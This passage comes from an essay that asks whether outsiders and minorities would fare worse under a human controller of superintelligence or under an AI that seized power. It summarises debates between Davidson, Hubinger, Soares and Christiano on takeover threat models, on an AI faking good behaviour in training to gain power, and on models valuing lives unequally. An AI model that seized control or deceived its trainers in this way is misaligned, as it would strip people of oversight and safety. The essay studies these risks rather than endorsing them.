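Governments have not agreed on anything like this. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in mid-2026, while the United States was shaping AI policy through executive power and company plans, without a treaty. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that the present course could shut billions of people out of AI's benefits and that there is no systematic way of sharing those benefits.

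Sharing control between countries would also do little for stigmatized people, because governments mostly represent majorities, and several governments may despise the same minority. The number of individuals who hold power, and how different they are, matters more for these people. If powerholders were a random sample of humanity, a group making up 1% of the world would have about a 10% chance of being represented among ten of them, a 63% chance among a hundred, and near certainty among ten thousand. Ten colleagues from one laboratory would not be a random sample, and quite possibly none of them would have a Roma friend or relative. *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to put the best number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to 1 million, assuming that they differ as much as people picked at random, though the author's best guess, allowing for what the models leave out, is higher.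 Having more powerholders also raises the risk of including someone who wants to destroy things, but Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do great damage alone.

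## Comparison with an AI that no human controls

The usual reason for accepting almost any human controller of superintelligence is fear of the alternative, an unaligned AI. But such an AI would have no compatriots or old enemies, and no caste that it considered unclean. An outsider with good reason to fear a human controller's loyalties might therefore wonder whether the AI would be a safer ruler.

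### Davidson's case

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson expects the average future AI to be more ethical than a person picked at random. He argues that evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness when they could get away with it, and that selfish people often still benefit from it. Others try to punish them, but can't read their minds or watch them all day. AI companies can do something close to both while training a model, so they can reward kindness and honesty much more consistently. He thinks this is why today's models seem more patient, honest and selfless than humans, who fall far short of their own moral standards.

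However, the average AI would not take over the world, and neither would the average person. If an AI seized power, its makers must have failed to make it accept human control, and they may have failed to give it good goals too. Suppose that 90 of every 100 AIs that companies might build have good goals and 10 have bad ones. If the bad ones are nine times as likely to seize power, half of AI takeovers will be by bad AIs. If they are only twice as likely, fewer than a fifth will be. Davidson leans towards something like the second case, because he thinks that whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on its long-run goals. An AI that wants everyone to flourish could take over to bring that about.

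People who seize power are unusual too. Davidson expects such a person to be self-obsessed and callous. He also notes that humans sometimes do evil out of sadism or revenge, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to torment anybody. A human might also handle threats disastrously where a superintelligence would not, he says, although a human who took its advice could avoid those mistakes.

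Davidson has a serious doubt about his own argument. Companies increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software. This rewards drives that make an AI productive rather than kind, including a wish to make progress minute by minute and an aversion to anything not strictly necessary for the task. An AI that ran the world on such drives might fill it with activity of no value to people. Davidson still expects some kindness to survive this training, and suggests companies could preserve more of it by training a coding system in a simulated firm, with colleagues and customers it has to treat well.

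Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong that Davidson was right only if giving an AI good goals is easy. Hubinger expected companies to rely more on rewarding results, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model, and thought this would make giving an AI good goals much harder. Davidson asked whether the difficulty affected only the chance of a takeover, or also how bad one would be. Hubinger said it affected both, because the same failure would produce the AI's wish for power and its other values.

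Another commenter objected to the first step, arguing that a clever enough AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour would be the best way to reach a position of power. Trainers would then learn nothing about its goals from rewarding good behaviour. This objection applies much less to humans, few of whom could fake good behaviour throughout childhood. Others pointed out that networks often learn something other than what their trainers intended. One network trained to spot tumours learned to spot the rulers in the photographs instead.

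### Tyrants and ordinary people

Only some of Davidson's reasons to fear a human ruler apply if the ruler is an ordinary person. Callousness and sadism are mostly traits of people who would seize the world. Selfishness and a taste for revenge are common, and the surveys of moral norms found many societies that treat revenge as a duty. But Davidson compares only how kind rulers would be overall. He leaves out an ordinary controller's preference for their own group, which would make some people safe and rich and leave others in danger.

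How someone gets control affects how much each of these matters. A commenter on the Forethought essay described an AI company that keeps a dangerous model contained but fails to protect the file that stores it. Whoever stole the file would need the will and the means to infiltrate a large company or the US government, and the commenter thought the typical result would be worse than the typical AI takeover. If companies guarded their models well, the people who ended up in control would probably be better on the whole. They might be officials and executives like those on the council in the Apex story, who never planned to rule anybody. Good security would therefore make control by a tyrant much less likely, but it would do very little about loyalty to one's own group.

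One commenter argued that Hitler looked after his inner circle and other Germans partly because he needed their cooperation, and that without this need he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The commenter saw no great moral difference between that and extinction, even if Hitler had spared the Germans he thought racially pure. Another replied that the difference was enormous, because survivors might one day build a better world. A German whom Hitler approved of would have had good reason to prefer him to a machine that killed everyone, but a Polish Jew would have died either way and could only have taken comfort in the survival of other people's descendants.

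Some participants hoped that human psychology would protect people. They argued that most of what humans want beyond food and safety, such as love, admiration or fear, comes from other humans, so a human ruler would want other people to exist. Critics answered that AI companions might be funnier and more attractive than real people. The hope is plausible, but even if a ruler did want other people to exist, this would do little for outsiders, because a few thousand admirers from the ruler's own country could supply all the love and admiration one person has time for.

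### Whether wide concern comes free

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI would not be impartial just because it had no group of its own, since the wish to include everyone, even minds quite unlike ours, is itself part of human values. People who call it narrow-minded to worry about AI replacing humanity often assume that any intelligent being would share that wish. *Cosmopolitan value*, an article in the same tradition, says that those people would be as horrified as anyone if they saw what a paperclip-making AI did with the universe. On this view, the two sides disagree about what such an AI would do, not about how far concern should extend.

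If Soares is right, having no favourites gives an AI no reason to care about anybody. An impartial AI could give every person a weight of 1 or every person a weight of 0. Human universalism grew out of such things as trade, religion and arguments about drowning children, and an AI might have learned about all of them without coming to share the values they led people to hold. A narrow-minded controller at least cares about some people, so an argument for caring about more people can start from that concern.

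*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) explains what a weight of 0 would mean. Plants and animals contain energy that an indifferent AI could use. If the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its power, Earth would freeze. People could also build a second superintelligence, so killing them would be easier than guarding against them forever. Soares compares humanity with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived and which survive because some people like them.

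Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, replied to both posts. He agreed that nobody should count on an AI having wide concern, but thought a very slight concern might be enough to keep people alive. He estimated that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The upper end of that range is supported by the fact that Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. With so little to gain, any small preference for or against people's survival would decide the outcome. Christiano observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would gladly spend far more on helping aliens or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

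He was not very reassuring, though. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference:

- AIs at war with one another might strip the Earth in a hurry, because a lead of a few days could decide which of them won.
- A fairly weak AI might carry out threats against people, or kill them because it couldn't otherwise be sure of them.
- An AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning this particular planet into a data centre.

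Soares expected one AI to win so quickly that there would be no long wars over resources. His deeper disagreement was about how an AI that cared slightly about humans would treat them. Humans care a little about fish, he argued, but given the power to grant fish their wishes, he would prefer to change them into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might change us in a similar way. Christiano answered that when ordinary people find their help is unwelcome, they try something else. He thought respect for other creatures' own wishes was a common enough part of caring that an AI might well have it too.

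*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives other ways slight concern could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the moral code of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. These examples show that a little concern does not guarantee a good life, but not how likely any of the outcomes is, and Soares and Yudkowsky say that they are not predictions.

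One participant in the exchange asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano conceded that an AI might have wishes that conflict with ours, but said he was disputing only the claim that it wouldn't care either way. The same question arises for human controllers, because someone with abundant resources could act on a small grudge as easily as on a small kindness.

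### What happened to Native Americans

Some people hope that an AI would trade with humanity instead of destroying it, because under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that comparative advantage didn't save Native Americans. Europeans could have traded with them and left them their land, but the land was worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

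Yudkowsky uses the case to warn about AI, but Hume and cousin_it used it to show how humans treat weaker people. Many of the settlers believed in a God who loved everyone.

The history also counts against Christiano's view that kind people consult those they help. From the nineteenth century, the United States and Canada sent Indigenous children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Some of the people who ran the schools thought they were helping the children, and kept running them for decades even though many parents objected.

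The comparison is a weaker guide to how much an AI would want the Earth. A continent was extremely valuable to seventeenth-century farmers, while a planet would be a tiny part of what a superintelligence could reach. A human controller could reach just as much, but might still want a particular place on Earth, such as a holy city, that would have no special value to an AI looking for sunlight.

### Whether AI models treat people alike

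An AI with no country of its own could still pick up prejudices from what people have written. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues tested this in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2024), by having 77 language models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". Models that companies had trained further for conversation showed less of this bias than models without that training, and training models on posts by American partisans increased it. The models belonged to no group, so they had evidently learned this way of talking about "us" and "them" from human writing. The study doesn't show which people a model would favour if it had to choose.

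*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, addressed that question. The researchers gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another from a terminal illness, and made them choose. They asked each question many times and calculated how much value a model's answers implied for each outcome. For each country, they fitted a curve of this form:

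value of saving *N* people = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Two countries' curves give an exchange rate between their citizens' lives. If *a* is 1 for both, and *b* is 2.3 for the first country and 0 for the second, then saving one person in the first is worth as much as saving ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, gave answers that valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones. They also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. An American company built the model, so the answers did not favor its makers' country. American aid follows almost the reverse pattern, and seems to give people in poor countries a tiny fraction of a citizen's weight. Poor foreigners might have done better under this model than under the US government, and Americans much worse.

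The result may depend more on the questions than on the model. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in format greatly change models' answers to such surveys. When they let GPT-4o say that it had no preference between two outcomes, it usually did. A model might also assume that patients in Pakistan are less likely to be treated than patients in the United States, in which case its answers would reflect a judgement about need. Surveys that ask Americans to assume that everyone has the same income have the same problem.

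The critics are probably right that the ten-to-one figure is not a stable value inside the model. But forced choices still matter, because an AI allocating scarce medicine couldn't always declare a tie, and a slight leaning could decide every close case in the same direction. In October 2025, a blogger who writes as Arctotherium repeated the test on newer models from several companies. Most still gave very unequal answers, by race as well as by country, but xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing everyone equally. Companies have since replaced most of those models, so the findings are better evidence of what training can produce than of how current models behave.

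All of these were commercial chatbots that followed instructions. An AI that had overthrown its makers would be a different system, and its treatment of people would depend on goals nobody intended. Still, the tests show that an AI can treat people unequally even though it has no nationality.

### How insiders and outsiders would fare

Different populations would fare differently under human and AI rule, and a single verdict on which is worse hides those differences. The table gives the most likely results for five kinds of ruler.

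| Ruler | Ruler's own group | Foreign populations | Rivals and stigmatized minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human with narrow concern | Rich and safe | Mostly alive; anywhere from rich to neglected | Loss of freedom, neglect or attack |
| Human who schemed for power | Safe while loyal | Neglect or exploitation | In grave danger |
| AI with good and impartial values | None | Thriving | Thriving |
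| AI with slight or distorted concern | None | Alive, perhaps in a form nobody would choose | The same as everyone else |
| Indifferent AI | None | Probably dead | Probably dead |

The comparison also needs a probability for each row. For the AI rows, one commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in power would kill more than 99% of people. The commenter later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. On the revised figures, a random person would have at least a 30% chance of dying, about the same in Norway as in Peru.

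People who cared only about survival should then prefer a human controller unless they thought that person more than 30% likely to kill them. Most foreigners would have little reason to think so. Even the larger hypothetical nuclear strike in Sagan and Valentino's survey, with 2 million civilian deaths, would have killed about one Iranian in forty. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of Cambodians, which is slightly below 30%. But the Nazis and their allies murdered about two thirds of Europe's Jews. A minority that expected a controller to hate it that much would be safer with the AI.

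These figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. Soares thinks an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, which would make nearly any human preferable for nearly any population. Davidson expects an AI that took over to have broadly good goals, which would favour the AI, especially for the groups a human would treat worst. The quality of survival also matters. A vengeful ruler might keep a people alive to punish them, which one commenter on the Forethought essay thought could be worse than extinction.

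The value of work done now also depends on which takeovers it would prevent. Research that makes AI more obedient might turn some AI takeovers into human ones. The commenters pointed out that it would mostly change cases where companies had narrowly failed to give an AI good goals, and such an AI is more likely to have kept some concern for people. For populations that a likely controller would neglect, the research would then be worth less than a comparison with the average AI takeover suggests. For populations that the controller would attack, it might do harm.
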